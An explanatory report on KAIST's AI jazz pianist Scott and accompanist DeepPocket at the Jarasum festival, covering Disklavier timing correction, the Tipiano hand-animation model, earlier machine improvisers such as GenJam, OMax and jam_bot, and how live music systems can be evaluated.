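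In a Disklavier, an electromagnet called a solenoid pushes up the back of each key. For a louder note, the solenoid pushes harder, and the key throws the hammer faster. Fioretti and colleagues put motion sensors on a key and its hammer and measured 72 strokes by a professional pianist. The key's speed just before the jack slipped away best predicted the hammer's final speed, so a solenoid has to get the key to the right speed by that point.

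A soft note takes longer to sound because the key and hammer move more slowly. Goebl, Bresin and Galembo (2005), in *Touch and temporal behavior of grand piano actions*, cite measurements in which a key took about 25 milliseconds to reach the bottom for a loud note and 160 for a quiet one. They assume that trained pianists know these differences by feel and allow for them, but software has to calculate them.

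### Getting soft and loud notes to sound together

Without correction, the notes of a chord with a loud melody note and soft notes underneath don't sound together. Goebl and colleagues also mention a Disklavier whose built-in correction wasn't working. When Bruno Repp measured it in 1996, the delays varied by about 110 milliseconds between loudness levels 30 and 100 on the MIDI scale, which goes up to 127. At 160 beats a minute, that is nearly as long as the short note in a swing rhythm.

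Yamaha's standard solution is a setting that makes every note equally late. CCRMA, Stanford University's computer music center, which has three Disklaviers, explains the setting online. When it is on, every note sounds exactly 500 milliseconds after the command arrives, because the piano holds back loud notes longer than soft ones. Switching it off makes the piano start each note immediately, so loud notes sound sooner than soft ones. CCRMA recommends this for most interactive uses. Lehrman (2011), in *Disabling Disklavier MIDI Input Delay*, advised against it, because the delay then varied between notes and the piano played fast repeated notes poorly.

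Software can also leave the setting off and make the correction itself:

sending time = intended time of the sound − delay at that loudness

Suppose that three notes should sound together at 10 seconds. The delays in this table are made up but realistic.

| Note | Piano's delay | Sent at 10.00 s, setting off | Sent at 10.00 s, setting on | Sending time with software correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
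| Soft | 150 ms | Sounds at 10.15 s | Sounds at 10.50 s | 9.85 s |
| Medium | 80 ms | Sounds at 10.08 s | Sounds at 10.50 s | 9.92 s |
| Loud | 40 ms | Sounds at 10.04 s | Sounds at 10.50 s | 9.96 s |

Bradshaw, Spangher and colleagues used this method for Aria-Duet (*The Ghost in the Keys*, 2025), a system in which a pianist and the Aria model take turns on one Disklavier. They calibrated the delay by hand for different loudness levels, and their program skips any note that is too late to play.

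A key also has to return before it can strike again, which takes about 50 milliseconds according to *Amanous* (Bae, 2026), a paper about composing for the Disklavier. This limits each key to about 20 notes a second. If Aria-Duet is about to repeat a note that is still sounding, it releases the key early to give it time to return.

This limit exposed a problem with the original Aria model, which had no commands for the sustain pedal and imitated the pedal by immediately striking notes again. The result was equivalent on a software piano, but pianists found it jarring on the Disklavier. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore trained the model further on music with pedal commands. Scott moved the pedals as well as the keys, so its output probably included pedal commands too.

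It is surprisingly hard to find out how large the correction should be. Bae checked six public data sets and found none that matched MIDI loudness with the measured delay before the sound. *Amanous* therefore assumes a curve that falls from 30 milliseconds for the softest note to 10 for the loudest:

delay = 30 − 20 × √(loudness / maximum loudness)

At a quarter of the maximum loudness, this gives 30 − 20 × 0.5 = 20 milliseconds. In a simulation, the correction reduced the average timing error from about 18 milliseconds to 0.4, but the simulated piano followed the same curve that the correction assumes. Repp's measurement suggests that the assumed range is much too narrow, at least for older instruments. A correction that varies by only 20 milliseconds would remove less than a fifth of the 110-millisecond spread he found.

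KAIST hasn't said which setting Scott used. The fixed delay would have done little harm mid-solo, because Scott could generate its notes half a second ahead, but it would have mattered more at the handover. Including the time needed to transcribe the microphone signal, Scott would have had to commit to its entry about 1.8 beats ahead at 160 beats a minute, compared with roughly one beat if the mechanical delay was 200 milliseconds.

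### How faithfully the piano plays

For *Measurement and reproduction accuracy of computer-controlled grand pianos* (2003), Goebl and Bresin recorded 964 notes on a late-1990s Disklavier and had the piano play them back. The largest timing errors were nearly 30 milliseconds, but the standard deviation was 5.5 milliseconds, so a typical error was well below the time a drummer's sound takes to reach a pianist across the stage.

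The piano was less accurate with loudness. It played very soft notes too loudly and very loud notes too softly. Its solenoids could accelerate the heavy hammer of a low C to only 2.4 metres a second and the lighter hammer of a high G to 3.5, while a pianist can reach about 5. A sound engineer can turn up the whole piano, but that doesn't restore the difference between an accent and the notes around it. Goebl and Bresin expected newer models to do significantly better.

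The solenoid also starts every note with a jerk, even if the original pianist pressed the key gently. This probably matters little to an audience. In a listening test that Goebl and colleagues describe, only half of the musicians could tell a struck key from a pressed one better than chance, and none could once the researchers removed the noise of the finger hitting the key.

### From notes to hands

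The reports don't name the motion model used at Jarasum, but it was most likely *Tipiano* (Bae, Kim et al., 2026) or a related model. *Tipiano*, which Nam's lab had published six months earlier with colleagues at Seoul National University and Yamaha, generates the movements of both hands from MIDI notes.

The hands first need a fingering, meaning a choice of finger for each note. A pianist might play D, F, A, C with the thumb, index finger, middle finger and little finger. Tipiano doesn't make this choice. In the main tests, it used fingerings that experts had annotated, but experts can't annotate an improvised solo in advance. The researchers therefore added an existing fingering program, which matched the experts' choices on 68.3 percent of notes after further training.

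Tipiano then works from the fingertips inwards, because the position of a finger that is pressing a key can hardly vary. For each combination of hand, finger and key, the researchers calculated the middle position of the fingertip in recordings of real pianists. When the right thumb plays D, Tipiano looks up the position for that combination. The recordings had enough examples to do this for 735 of the 880 possible combinations, and the researchers estimated the rest from neighbouring keys. Fingers that aren't playing hover about 14 millimetres above the keyboard.

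These positions alone would make the fingers jump from key to key, so two neural networks adjust the paths between positions. One of the networks uses Aria's internal description of the music, so that the hand can approach a loud chord differently from a quiet one. While a finger is pressing a key, the networks can slide it only towards or away from the pianist, which keeps it on the right key.

Tipiano next estimates the wrist's position from the average distance between wrist and fingertips in that part of the keyboard, and another network refines that estimate. The wrist and five fingertips make up six of the hand's 21 points. A last network, which learned from recordings how fingers bend together, fills in the 15 joints between them.

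Tipiano processes music in eight-second windows. To use it on a newly improvised solo, Scott would have had to generate several seconds of music in advance, or KAIST would have needed a version that needed less music at a time. With prepared material, the team could have calculated the movements and corrected the fingering before the festival.

### What the errors look like

To check whether the fingers play the right notes, Bae and colleagues look at which key each fingertip is above and whether it has gone low enough to press it. Precision is the share of these presses that match a note in the music, and recall is the share of the notes that have a matching press. The F1 score combines them:

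F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Hand motion | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mean joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of real pianists | 0.839 | 0.670 | 0.739 | – |
| Earlier diffusion model | 0.100 | 0.163 | 0.121 | 64.8 mm |
| Tipiano, expert fingering | 0.843 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 32.8 mm |
| Tipiano, predicted fingering | 0.535 | 0.899 | 0.661 | 39.4 mm |

With expert fingering, Tipiano presses almost every key it should, but about one press in six is on a key that should be silent. On screen, these errors look like a finger sinking into a neighbouring key that isn't moving. With predicted fingering, the more relevant case for an improvised solo, nearly half of the presses are wrong. Bae and colleagues measured F1 before the final smoothing, which slightly shifts the timing of the presses, so the finished animation may be a little less accurate.

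Tipiano scores better than the recordings it learned from because the researchers filmed those pianists without markers on their hands, so a computer had to estimate where their fingers were. Its estimates sometimes put a fingertip above a key or between two keys, or had it arrive at the wrong time. Taking the middle of many estimates removes much of this error.

The mean joint error of 32.8 millimetres measures the distance from one pianist's actual movements, including those of idle fingers and of hands that are resting or turning a page. The error is larger than the width of a white key, 23.5 millimetres, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the animated hands play wrong notes, since two people can play the same notes correctly with their wrists several centimetres apart.

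In a study with 41 participants, viewers strongly preferred Tipiano to the earlier model. They preferred the real pianists' movements to Tipiano's, but by less than one point on a seven-point scale. They also preferred the version with expert fingering to the one with predicted fingering, and Bae and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters most to ordinary viewers. Five professional pianists were more critical. All of them missed the small movements that prepare the hand for the next note, and four found the wrists stiff. One noticed that the hand kept returning to a neutral position.

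Four of the five professional pianists found the version with predicted fingering the most musical of the generated ones, even though it pressed many wrong keys. Its mistakes forced the hands to move around more, and Bae and colleagues think the pianists took this extra movement for preparation.

Contact errors are easier to see in augmented reality than in a fully animated scene, where an animator can lower any virtual key that a finger touches. At Jarasum, the picture showed a real piano, so if the figure's finger landed on E while the Disklavier played F, viewers might have seen the F key go down by itself. The mismatch would be obvious in a close-up of the keyboard but almost invisible in a wide shot of the stage.

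Timing causes similar problems because cameras and video processing delay the picture. The animated pianist has to match the delayed keys on the screen, not the sound. A Yamaha manual describes a setting that delays the piano by up to half a second to match late video. That works for a recorded show, but with a live band it would put the piano behind the drummer.

### Learned movement and simulated physics

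Another way to animate a pianist is to simulate the physics of the hand and piano. The program learns to control the joints of a virtual hand through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for pressing the right keys. Because the fingers physically push the virtual keys, the method can be very precise. One such system, RoboPianist, had a precision of 0.996, although it missed about a fifth of the notes.

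This reward doesn't require the hand to look human, and the pianists in the Tipiano study found RoboPianist mechanical. *FürElise* (2024), the source of Tipiano's recordings, combines physics with movements learned from 10 hours of playing by 15 elite pianists to get both advantages. But according to Bae and colleagues, its training takes one to three days for each piece.

Three days is too long to animate a newly improvised solo. Tipiano trained for about six hours in total and can then handle new pieces. Given expert fingering, its F1 stayed between 0.88 and 0.94 across musical periods from Baroque to jazz. Learned movement is therefore the more practical choice for Scott, although some finger movements won't quite match what the piano plays.

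Better recordings could reduce that drawback. *SKY-Piano* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026), from a project of Seoul National University, KAIST and Yamaha, presents 11 hours of playing by seven professional and 12 amateur pianists. The team used optical motion capture instead of estimating hand positions from ordinary video. Eight infrared cameras tracked small reflective markers on the hands and arms 120 times a second, and another eight tracked the body. A Disklavier recorded the notes. Because fingers hide one another from the cameras, the median marker was missing 14 percent of the time, and those at the base of the thumb were missing 44 percent of the time.

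The researchers then tested Tipiano on five of the professional pianists, one at a time, each time after training it further on the other four of the five.

| Version of Tipiano | F1 | Mean joint error |
|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 0.93 | 65.9 mm |
| With further training | 0.66 | 48.8 mm |

The hands came closer to those of the real pianists but seemed to miss far more keys. This is because the motion-capture markers sat on the fingernails, several millimetres from the points Tipiano had originally learned to predict. After further training, it predicted the position of the nails, but the test still used height limits meant for the old points. The lower F1 is therefore mostly a measurement error, and such scores are fragile because a few millimetres can decide whether a finger counts as pressing a key.

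Tipiano generates only hands, but an animated pianist also needs arms, shoulders and a head, which SKY-Piano covers. Their movements could have come from recordings like SKY-Piano's, from another model, or from animators, perhaps at Studio Meta K. SKY-Piano consists mainly of exercises and classical pieces, so a figure trained on it might sit at the piano like a classically trained pianist.

### What a visible pianist is for

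Musicians coordinate by watching one another. A bassist can see from a raised hand that a chord is coming, and a glance can end a solo. In Aria-Duet, the pianist instead presses the left pedal to hand over to the model and presses it again to take back control. The pedal is unambiguous, but the model can't signal to the pianist that it is about to finish.

The moving keys of a Disklavier don't solve this. In one loud note that Goebl and Bresin analysed, the key started to move 26 milliseconds before the hammer hit the string, too late for anyone to react. But an animated figure could lift its hands a full beat before Scott should come in, once the software has calculated when that is, provided that the musicians could see the screen. The reports don't mention whether they could.

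But the pianists found that Tipiano's hands lacked this preparation. If Scott's figure moved the same way, it would have given the other players little warning, even with a screen in front of them. To serve as a cue, the figure would need deliberate gestures at entrances and endings, which animators could add without improving the rest of the motion.

The figure makes it clearer to the audience who is playing. The bass, drums and piano sound together, and listeners at the back of a festival crowd can't see the keys. A pianist on a screen who starts moving when Scott takes over shows them whose solo it is. The Tipiano study also gives some evidence that movement affects how people judge a performance. Participants preferred the real pianists' movements for both realism and musical expressiveness. The videos presumably had the same music, so the difference must have come from the hands. But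 the study only compared animations with each other, so it doesn't show that a figure is better than no figure.

A sceptic could call the animated pianist spectacle, since removing it wouldn't change the notes. The OhmyNews reviewer's comparison of Scott with the witty pianist in *Soul* supports this objection somewhat, because we can't tell how much of that impression came from the solos and how much from a lively character on a screen.

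The figure can also mislead, because an animated pianist looks equally spontaneous whether the solo is improvised or prepared. It also shows a single performer, although the performance comes from a score follower, a music model, a motion model and perhaps a human operator. The audience would see whose turn it was to play, but not how much of the solo the machine had improvised.

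## Which machines improvised with people before, and what was new at Jarasum

Nam told The Korea Times that the performances marked "a significant advance from simply playing predefined music". In the Korean version of his statement, quoted by 김, he makes a more modest claim, that Jarasum was an example, on a real stage, of AI going beyond predetermined music to make music with people by listening to them.

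The modest version of the claim is easy to accept, at least for DeepPocket, but the stronger version depends on what Jarasum is compared with. It was a large step for KAIST, because in the lab's earlier concerts the machine mostly played notes that a composer had written. Elsewhere, though, machines had been improvising with people since the 1980s.

### From Haydn to jazz at KAIST

In 2019 Dasaem Jeong, Nam and colleagues presented VirtuosoNet, a neural network that plays written piano music expressively. A score gives the notes and their nominal lengths but doesn't specify exactly how much to slow down at the end of a phrase or how loudly to play each note of a chord. VirtuosoNet learned this from human performances matched to their scores. For each written note, it predicts the tempo, loudness, length, pedalling and a small shift in timing. It processes notes, beats and bars in separate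 layers because loudness can change with every note, while tempo usually changes more gradually. VirtuosoNet may play a written note late or softly, but it doesn't change the pitch.

In April 2022, an AI pianist from Nam's lab and Jeong, by then a professor at Sogang University, performed on three days at the Daejeon Arts Center. KAIST Graduate School of Culture Technology's *Daejeon Arts Center Spring Festival 'Haydn Avent' AI Pianist Performance* (2022) describes a different task for each day. On the first day, it played a Haydn sonata in a "piano performance battle" with the pianist Soobin Kim. On the second, it reproduced Kun Woo Paik's playing of Beethoven's "Tempest" sonata, so Paik had already made the musical choices. On the third, it accompanied the trumpeter Seunggu Im in a Haydn concerto.

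The lab then worked with the soprano Sumi Jo in June 2023 and June 2024. The Korea Times reported that the AI adjusted the timing of the piano accompaniment in the 2023 performance. The lab also worked with the flautist Jasmin Choi on a concert in October 2023, and four pieces at the X-Space concerts in September 2024 used live piano transcription and score following.

Scott's closest predecessor was MACLab's "AI Serenade", in which an AI piano and a human pianist took turns on stage in April 2025, 18 months before Jarasum. MACLab says the AI listened to the human and continued the music without a break, so that the two completed a piece together. This could mean that the AI improvised its turns, or that it played the next passage of a written piece.

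| Performance | Set in advance | Left to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Haydn sonata, 2022 | Notes | Probably tempo and loudness |
| Beethoven sonata, 2022 | Notes and Paik's interpretation | Little or nothing |
| Haydn trumpet concerto, 2022 | Notes | Probably timing |
| Sumi Jo, 2023 | Notes | Timing |
| AI Serenade, 2025 | Not stated | When to continue, possibly the notes |
| Scott, 2026 | A score, and probably the notes in some sets | When to enter, and new solos in some sets |
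| DeepPocket, 2026 | Possibly chords and tempo | Bass and drum parts |

The lab's interest in jazz also predates the festival. Three days before AI Serenade, the lab's partner center hosted the jazz pianist Hayoung Lyou and the AI researcher Keunwoo Choi for a performance and talks about jazz improvisation and large language models. Choi joined Nam's department as an adjunct professor two months later, according to MACLab's news page. It is unknown whether either of them worked on Scott or DeepPocket.

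### Solos from rules, evolution and memory

*A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) surveys 184 systems that play with musicians in real time and traces the field back at least four decades, to early experiments in which networked computers composed live by following rules. Voyager, by the trombonist and composer George Lewis, was one of the first programs to add its own music to a human performance. Lewis built it in the 1980s and has updated it ever since, according to BroadwayWorld's *Tod Machover's ALREADY AND NOT YET to Premiere at Boston Symphony Orchestra*.

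Voyager produces notes from random numbers, within settings such as scale, register and density. It analyses what the human plays and may change its settings in response or play independently, and it continues if the human stops. In 2004 Lewis's software played the solo part on a Disklavier in his *Virtual Concerto* with the American Composers Orchestra. So a computer improvised on this kind of piano, with human musicians and before an audience, 22 years before Scott. However, Voyager plays free improvisation, so it doesn't have to keep track of its place in a standard.

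GenJam, which the computer scientist and trumpeter John Biles introduced in 1994, plays standards. The program receives a tune's chords and tempo in advance and stores each bar of a solo as eight numbers, one for every half-beat. A 0 is a rest, a 15 holds the previous note, and the numbers from 1 to 14 are steps on a scale that suits the current chord, so GenJam can't choose a note outside that scale.

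Biles trained it by listening to its solos and pressing one key for good passages and another for bad ones. A genetic algorithm then bred new bars from the better-rated ones. It cut two bars at the same point, swapped their ends, and altered some of the results, for example by reversing them.

By the late 1990s, GenJam could also trade four-bar phrases with Biles on trumpet. It converted his last phrase into numbers, altered them and played the result over the next four bars. In a simplified version where 1 is the root of the chord, if Biles played D, F, A, C over Dm7, GenJam would store 1, 3, 5, 7. If it then reversed those numbers and played them over G7, the notes would be F, D, B, G. The answer resembles the human phrase and fits the new chord. Newspapers reported something similar about Scott's new solos.

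OMax, which Gérard Assayag, Shlomo Dubnov and others developed in Paris from about 2004, needs neither rules of harmony nor training by a listener. It records the musician during the performance and links places where the same notes recur. Suppose a pianist plays D, F, A, C, B and later F, A, C, E. Both passages contain F, A, C, so OMax can start the first and switch to the second after those notes, producing D, F, A, C, E, which the pianist never played. Each join sounds natural because the notes before it are the same in both places. But OMax can only reuse the musician's own material, and the original version does not plan where the music is going.

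Its successor ImproteK, by Jérôme Nika, Marc Chemillier and Assayag, adds a plan, such as the chord sequence of a tune. It labels each beat in its memory with a chord and searches for stretches whose labels match the coming chords. If the next three bars are Dm7, G7 and Cmaj7, it can reuse a passage that the pianist played over these chords in another tune. It can also take a passage played over Em7, A7 and Dmaj7 and move it down a tone. If only the first two chords match, it copies two bars and searches again. Because it uses the coming chords as well as the last note, ImproteK can prepare for a chord change, as a human soloist does.

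Guy Hoffman and Gil Weinberg gave the machine improviser a body with Shimon, a marimba-playing robot they built at Georgia Tech. It first performed with a human pianist in 2009. In one mode, the robot kept a record of the pianist's recent rhythms, pitches and loudness, and chose its own notes at random from that record, about a bar behind. It was more likely to choose newer notes, so its playing became denser soon after the pianist's did. Shimon also moved its head to the beat and towards the other player, which gave the pianist visible cues.

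These programs could already pick up someone's melody and rhythm in a solo, so it is hard to call that new. A large neural network can contribute something else because it has learned from thousands of hours of other people's music. When a pianist plays an unfamiliar phrase, OMax can only recombine what the pianist has played, while a model like Aria can continue with a phrase typical of musicians it has never played with. If Scott used such a model, its solos may have been more varied than GenJam's, but the basic musical situation was the same.

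### Bass and drums for a jazz pianist

DeepPocket also has older predecessors. Hori, Nakamura and Sagayama (2017), in *Jazz Piano Trio Synthesizing System Based on HMM and DNN*, cite a series of Japanese "jazz session systems" from 1994 to 2004. One, by Masataka Goto and colleagues in 1996, provided a computer bassist and drummer for a human pianist. The computer players reacted to one another as well as to the pianist and appeared on a screen as animated figures. Hori and colleagues object that such systems relied on rules of thumb and hand-labeled training data.

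Their own system learned how the instruments relate from jazz trio performances of 12 tunes, about 2,000 bars in all. It describes each bar with 68 numbers, such as how many notes it has, how loud they are and how many fall off the beat. It then sorts the bass bars into four general types with eight variants each, and does the same for the drums. Based on the piano part, one network chooses the type for each bar and a second chooses the variant.

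To turn a style into bass notes, the program starts with the chord and the scale that goes with it. It then draws each note at random from a bell curve:

next note ~ Normal(average of the bar's notes so far, (σ/2)²)

The spread σ comes from the intervals that real bassists played in that style. Suppose the bass has played D and F, MIDI notes 38 and 41, and σ is 4 semitones. Their average is 39.5 and the curve's standard deviation is 2, so about two-thirds of draws fall between 37.5 and 41.5. Over Dm7, that favours D, E and F. The bass therefore moves mostly in small steps, as most bass lines do.

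The program builds a rhythm by repeatedly splitting notes, starting with one that lasts the whole bar. In each round, a note may stay as it is, split in half, or become a shorter note and a rest. Four rounds can produce notes as short as a quarter of a beat. The probability of each split also depends on the style, so a busy piano passage can lead to a busier drum part.

The first network chose the wrong type for 26 percent of bass bars and 49 percent of drum bars. Random guessing among four equally common types would be wrong 75 percent of the time, so the piano part evidently contains a lot of information about the bass and less about the drums. Four students rated the result for one new tune 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the best earlier method. Such a small test is weak evidence that the system was better.

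The 2017 system also worked offline, processing a finished piano performance. Hori and colleagues named a real-time version as a future goal. DeepPocket worked while the pianist was still playing. This was an advance on the 2017 system, though the rule-based systems of the 1990s had already worked live.

### jam_bot and Jordan Rudess

The closest recent parallel to Jarasum is jam_bot, which the MIT Media Lab developed with Jordan Rudess, the keyboardist of the progressive metal band Dream Theater. According to *A model of virtuosity* (Taylor, 2024), Lancelot Blanchard started with a music transformer by Anna Huang and trained it further on bass lines, chords and melodies that Rudess had recorded for the purpose. The system receives MIDI from a keyboard and returns MIDI, which a synthesizer plays.

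*The jam_bot, a Real-Time System for Collaborative Free Improvisation* (Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can lead, accompany, or alternate with the human. Its role depends on what music it receives and what information controls its output. Rudess also structured his training improvisations to suit each role. For example, recordings in which the melody and accompaniment are easy to separate help teach a model to accompany.

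The first public concert took place at the Media Lab on 21 September 2024. According to the programme in Arts at MIT's *Jordan and the jam_bot* (2024), Rudess played two of the nine pieces without AI, and the model's task varied across the other seven.

| Piece | The model's part |
|---|---|
| Lead by Code | Melodies over Rudess's chords and bass |
| Synthetic Dreams | Phrases in alternation with Rudess |
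| Symbiotic Rhapsody | Bass lines under Rudess's melody, with Camilla Bäckman on violin |
| Freeform Frequencies | Chords and bass under Rudess's melody |
| Fugue in Digital Minor | Answers to Rudess's improvised counterpoint |
| Veil of Truth | A 16-bar solo over the chords of a written song |
| Whispers of the Machine | Its own chords, with the musicians joining in |

"Veil of Truth" is a close precedent for Scott because a neural network played its own solo on stage, over a set chord sequence at the end of a song that people were performing. The model's role in "Symbiotic Rhapsody" and "Freeform Frequencies" resembles DeepPocket's. But in "Freeform Frequencies" the model chose the harmony and Rudess fitted his melody to it, while DeepPocket had to fit the pianists' harmony.

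Rudess had considerable control over the system. A screen showed him what the model was about to play, and he could restart it or cut it off with a kill switch. He also changed the model's role as he played. Taylor quotes Blanchard as calling Rudess "the mastermind of everything that's happening". The audience watched a sculpture with petal-shaped panels that moved according to what the model was playing and would play next. Perry Naseck, who designed it, compared its movements to the nods and eye contact between jazz musicians that help an audience anticipate what is coming.

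The developers' later paper, *Enhancing Expressive Musical Conversation in the jam_bot* (Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues, 2026), reports that the system's earlier modes restricted the tempo, the form or the players' roles. The new version can trade phrases freely at varying tempos. It also models loudness, which makes the sequences longer, so the developers had to make the model run faster. The new version compensates for the delay of the instrument that plays its notes, which Scott also needed to do because of the Disklavier's delay.

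On 3 October 2026, six days before the first performance at Jarasum, Rudess and jam_bot gave two concerts at MIT. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Research Joins the Stage* (2026) announced that, for the first time in the project, jam_bot would supply the singers of the MIT Chamber Chorus with new music during the performance. This reverses the usual arrangement, because people perform notes that a machine has just made up. BroadwayWorld's *Jordan Rudess to Debut jam_bot AI at MIT Future Fest* (2026) gives the capacity as 300 for each concert. Its headline wrongly calls the event jam_bot's debut, which had happened two years earlier. Nixon (2026), in *The Jam-Bot Livestreams*, gave the event four stars.

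Naseck and Blanchard of the MIT team also claim novelty, writing in *The JAM_BOT* that they know of no real-time system using generative AI in live performance "at the level at which the JAM_BOT operates". Like "a significant advance", the phrase is too vague to test. Zheng and colleagues criticise jam_bot for depending on one artist's style and on hand-designed interaction strategies, which makes it hard to use with other musicians. KAIST has a good case here, because its two systems played with 12 musicians. The case would be stronger if the team disclosed how much it had adjusted the systems for each musician.

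### Where Scott and DeepPocket fit

Kim and colleagues define a live music agent as a system that works in real time, responds to or produces music, and makes some decisions of its own. They include only systems that have learned from data or whose output can vary between performances. DeepPocket easily meets this definition if the press accounts are right. Scott meets it when generating a solo, but when playing prepared notes at the right moment, it is closer to the score followers that Dannenberg and others built from 1984 on. A score follower with a learned component could still meet the definition.

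The survey describes systems under four headings: how people use them, how people interact with them, the technology, and the wider environment, including economic and social effects. KAIST's announcement gives useful information on the first two but much less on the technology, and it leaves out wider matters such as how the musicians shared the credit.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the limits of earlier systems with the example of improvising in MIDI over a fixed chord sequence. Scott's task, as far as it is known, looks a lot like this. Kim and colleagues expect future agents to play many styles, accept many kinds of input, and sometimes take more initiative than the humans. DeepPocket accepted at least piano and apparently guitar as input, but no source reports that it played anything except accompaniment. In the survey's terms, both Scott and DeepPocket are specialists.

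### Composing beforehand and improvising live

Another Korean concert four months earlier shows what "predefined" can mean. In June 2026 the National Gugak Orchestra, which plays traditional Korean music, performed five pieces by Jieum, an AI composer from the company Pozalabs. According to Herald Business, each piece took Jieum an average of seven days. Jieum drew on a survey of 167 audience members, and human arrangers then reworked its output.

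The arrangers substantially changed the pieces. 김백찬 (Kim Baek-chan), who arranged two of them, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that he kept as much of the melody and harmony as he could but gave some electronic lines to Korean instruments. He also removed Japanese and Chinese instrument sounds, which he thought the AI had confused with Korean ones because it had learned from so little Korean traditional music. 고승희 of Herald Business reports that researchers, developers and composers worked together for about four months.

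In one piece, players of three Korean instruments improvised together over a pop beat that Jieum had designed. The piece combined AI music with improvisation, but only the humans could react during the performance. If a player had slowed down, the beat would not have slowed with them. The pianists at Jarasum could change what DeepPocket played next, so Nam's distinction describes a real difference between the two concerts. Jieum's concert has no known link to Nam's team. The KAIST professor on stage, the brain scientist Jeong Jae-seung, was there as a host.

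A concert on 25 November 2026 could cause a similar confusion, because an "AI piano" played by itself alongside a string quartet and ballet dancers. *AI 피아노의 '나홀로 연주'* (이선민, 2026) names the production company Glitchrude and the technology company Emotionwave, and doesn't mention KAIST. The AI analysed the scores and generated the performance data beforehand, and people then corrected what didn't work on a real piano. This cut the preparation time per piece from about two weeks to a quarter of that. VirtuosoNet did the same task in 2019, and it involves no improvisation.

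### What had no precedent

AI jazz had been played at Jarasum before 2026. The jazz critic 남무성 (2024) describes a television documentary in which an AI and jazz musicians competed behind a curtain at an earlier festival, and the audience narrowly preferred the musicians. 남무성 couldn't tell whether the AI had improvised, and it didn't play together with the musicians.

| At Jarasum | Earlier example |
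|---|---|
| A machine improvises with people on stage | Voyager, from the 1980s |
| It answers a jazz soloist's phrase over set chords | GenJam, 1990s |
| A computer bassist and drummer react to a pianist | Goto and colleagues, 1996 |
| A neural network takes a solo in a concert piece | jam_bot, 2024 |
| A machine takes turns with a pianist on a Disklavier | Aria-Duet, 2025 |
| Moving images or objects represent the machine | Goto's animated players, Shimon's head, jam_bot's sculpture |

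Scott's combination of abilities seems to be new. It followed the players through the score, entered at the right place and, in some sets, generated a solo for an acoustic piano. No earlier system is known to have done all of this in one tune. GenJam relies on a fixed tempo, and in Aria-Duet, which Bradshaw and colleagues built, the pianist has to press a pedal to hand over to the machine. Scott is more an engineering achievement than a new way of improvising, but joining these parts is difficult because a mistake by the score follower puts even a good solo over the wrong chords.

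The number of musicians is also unusual, since jam_bot's concerts have centred on the person who helped train it. A system that has to play with a dozen people can't depend on one player's habits. Older programs such as OMax have also worked with many musicians, but they learn from each player on the spot and don't need what they learned from others.

DeepPocket has the best claim to a musical advance, but only if it wasn't given the chords or tempo beforehand. If it had a lead sheet and a count-in, it would be a more modern version of a system Goto's team had running in 1996.

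## How well live music systems play, and how that can be measured

Whether DeepPocket had the chords in advance affects how much credit it deserves, but doesn't show whether the music was good. The public evidence of the music's quality is KAIST's announcement and one favourable review. By early December 2026, no comments from the 12 musicians, audience figures or recordings had turned up.

The announcement is mostly about what the AI can do. Juhan Nam's statement in The Korea Times that AI can listen to musicians and make music alongside them could be true whether the set was dull or exciting. The OhmyNews review is independent, like the four-star review of jam_bot, but has little detail about Scott. It compares Scott with a film character and doesn't describe what it played. The same reviewer described the drummer Nate Smith's trio in detail, noting that Smith blended into the group instead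 of taking long solos and mentioning the keyboardist's use of the pitch wheel.

The closest thing to a musician's assessment is of an older KAIST system. In June 2024 the soprano Sumi Jo sang with the lab's AI piano before about 3,000 people, then patted the instrument and told it "very well done", according to Herald Business. The reporter also noticed that the piano paused at the song's climax, as a human accompanist might. But Jo is a visiting professor at KAIST, the newspaper's parent company hosted the event, and few singers would criticise an accompanist on stage.

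The 26 pieces show that the team could get its systems working repeatedly, over three days and with different people, but they are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if none of them broke down, the true failure rate could be as high as 11 percent, because a system that fails that often still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 26 pieces. For the eight pieces in which 김 says DeepPocket kept up from beginning to end, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 31 percent. Pieces with the same pianist on the same stage also tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger. Counting breakdowns also doesn't distinguish a boring performance from a brilliant one.

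### Beats and fit

Researchers have recordings, so they can do better than counting pieces. Beat F1 is a common measure of how well a machine's part agrees with the band's beat. A program detects the beats in the part and compares them with the true ones, usually allowing an error of up to 70 milliseconds. F1 combines precision and recall as it did for the animated hands, with beats in place of key presses.

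Good jazz can score badly on this measure. Bassists often play "in two", with a note on every other beat. If the program detects only those notes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67, even if the bassist's timing is perfect. A pianist may also play chords only on the off-beats. At 160 beats a minute, a swung off-beat comes 250 milliseconds after the beat, so the pianist would score 0 if the program mistook those chords for beats.

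Another measure, COCOLA, rates how well a part fits the rest of the music. It supplied the scores for fit in the streaming and LiveBand studies. It comes from a neural network trained by contrastive learning, which means that the network practises telling real pairs from false ones. Given one part a, the network has to pick out its real partner b from a group of candidates, and the penalty is

−log( exp(s(a,b)) / Σ exp(s(a,b′)) )

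where s is the network's score for a pair and the sum covers all the candidates b′. If the real partner scores 3 and three others score 1 each, the network gives the real one a probability of 71 percent and the penalty is 0.34. After training, researchers use s as a rating for parts that a machine has generated.

This rewards combinations that resemble the training data. Jazz pianists sometimes clash with the written chord on purpose, playing a phrase a semitone away from it for a bar or two before returning. A network trained mostly on pop may rate the phrase as a mismatch.

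In a piece that the AI composer Jieum wrote for the National Gugak Orchestra, a piano solo suddenly left the chord progression for jazzier chords. The arranger 김백찬 told Kyunghyang Shinmun that composers usually avoid such a change because it might sound awkward, but that he found it bold and attractive. He had time to consider it, though. In a live set, whether an unexpected chord works depends partly on what the other musicians do in the next second, so a program that scores each moment separately can't distinguish a mistake from a good idea.

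Recognising a musician's style is different from judging how well they play. 유 reports that the Cambridge and Queen Mary researchers have released their model of 20 jazz pianists' styles and a web application. With a suitable recording, anyone could check whether Scott sounds more like Bill Evans or Oscar Peterson. But the model would probably identify Evans even from a poor performance.

### Asking listeners and players

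Listening tests avoid some of these problems, because people can enjoy a clash. But the tests usually use short excerpts, which hide when a solo fails to develop. Listeners also judge the combined result, including anything the human player did to repair it.

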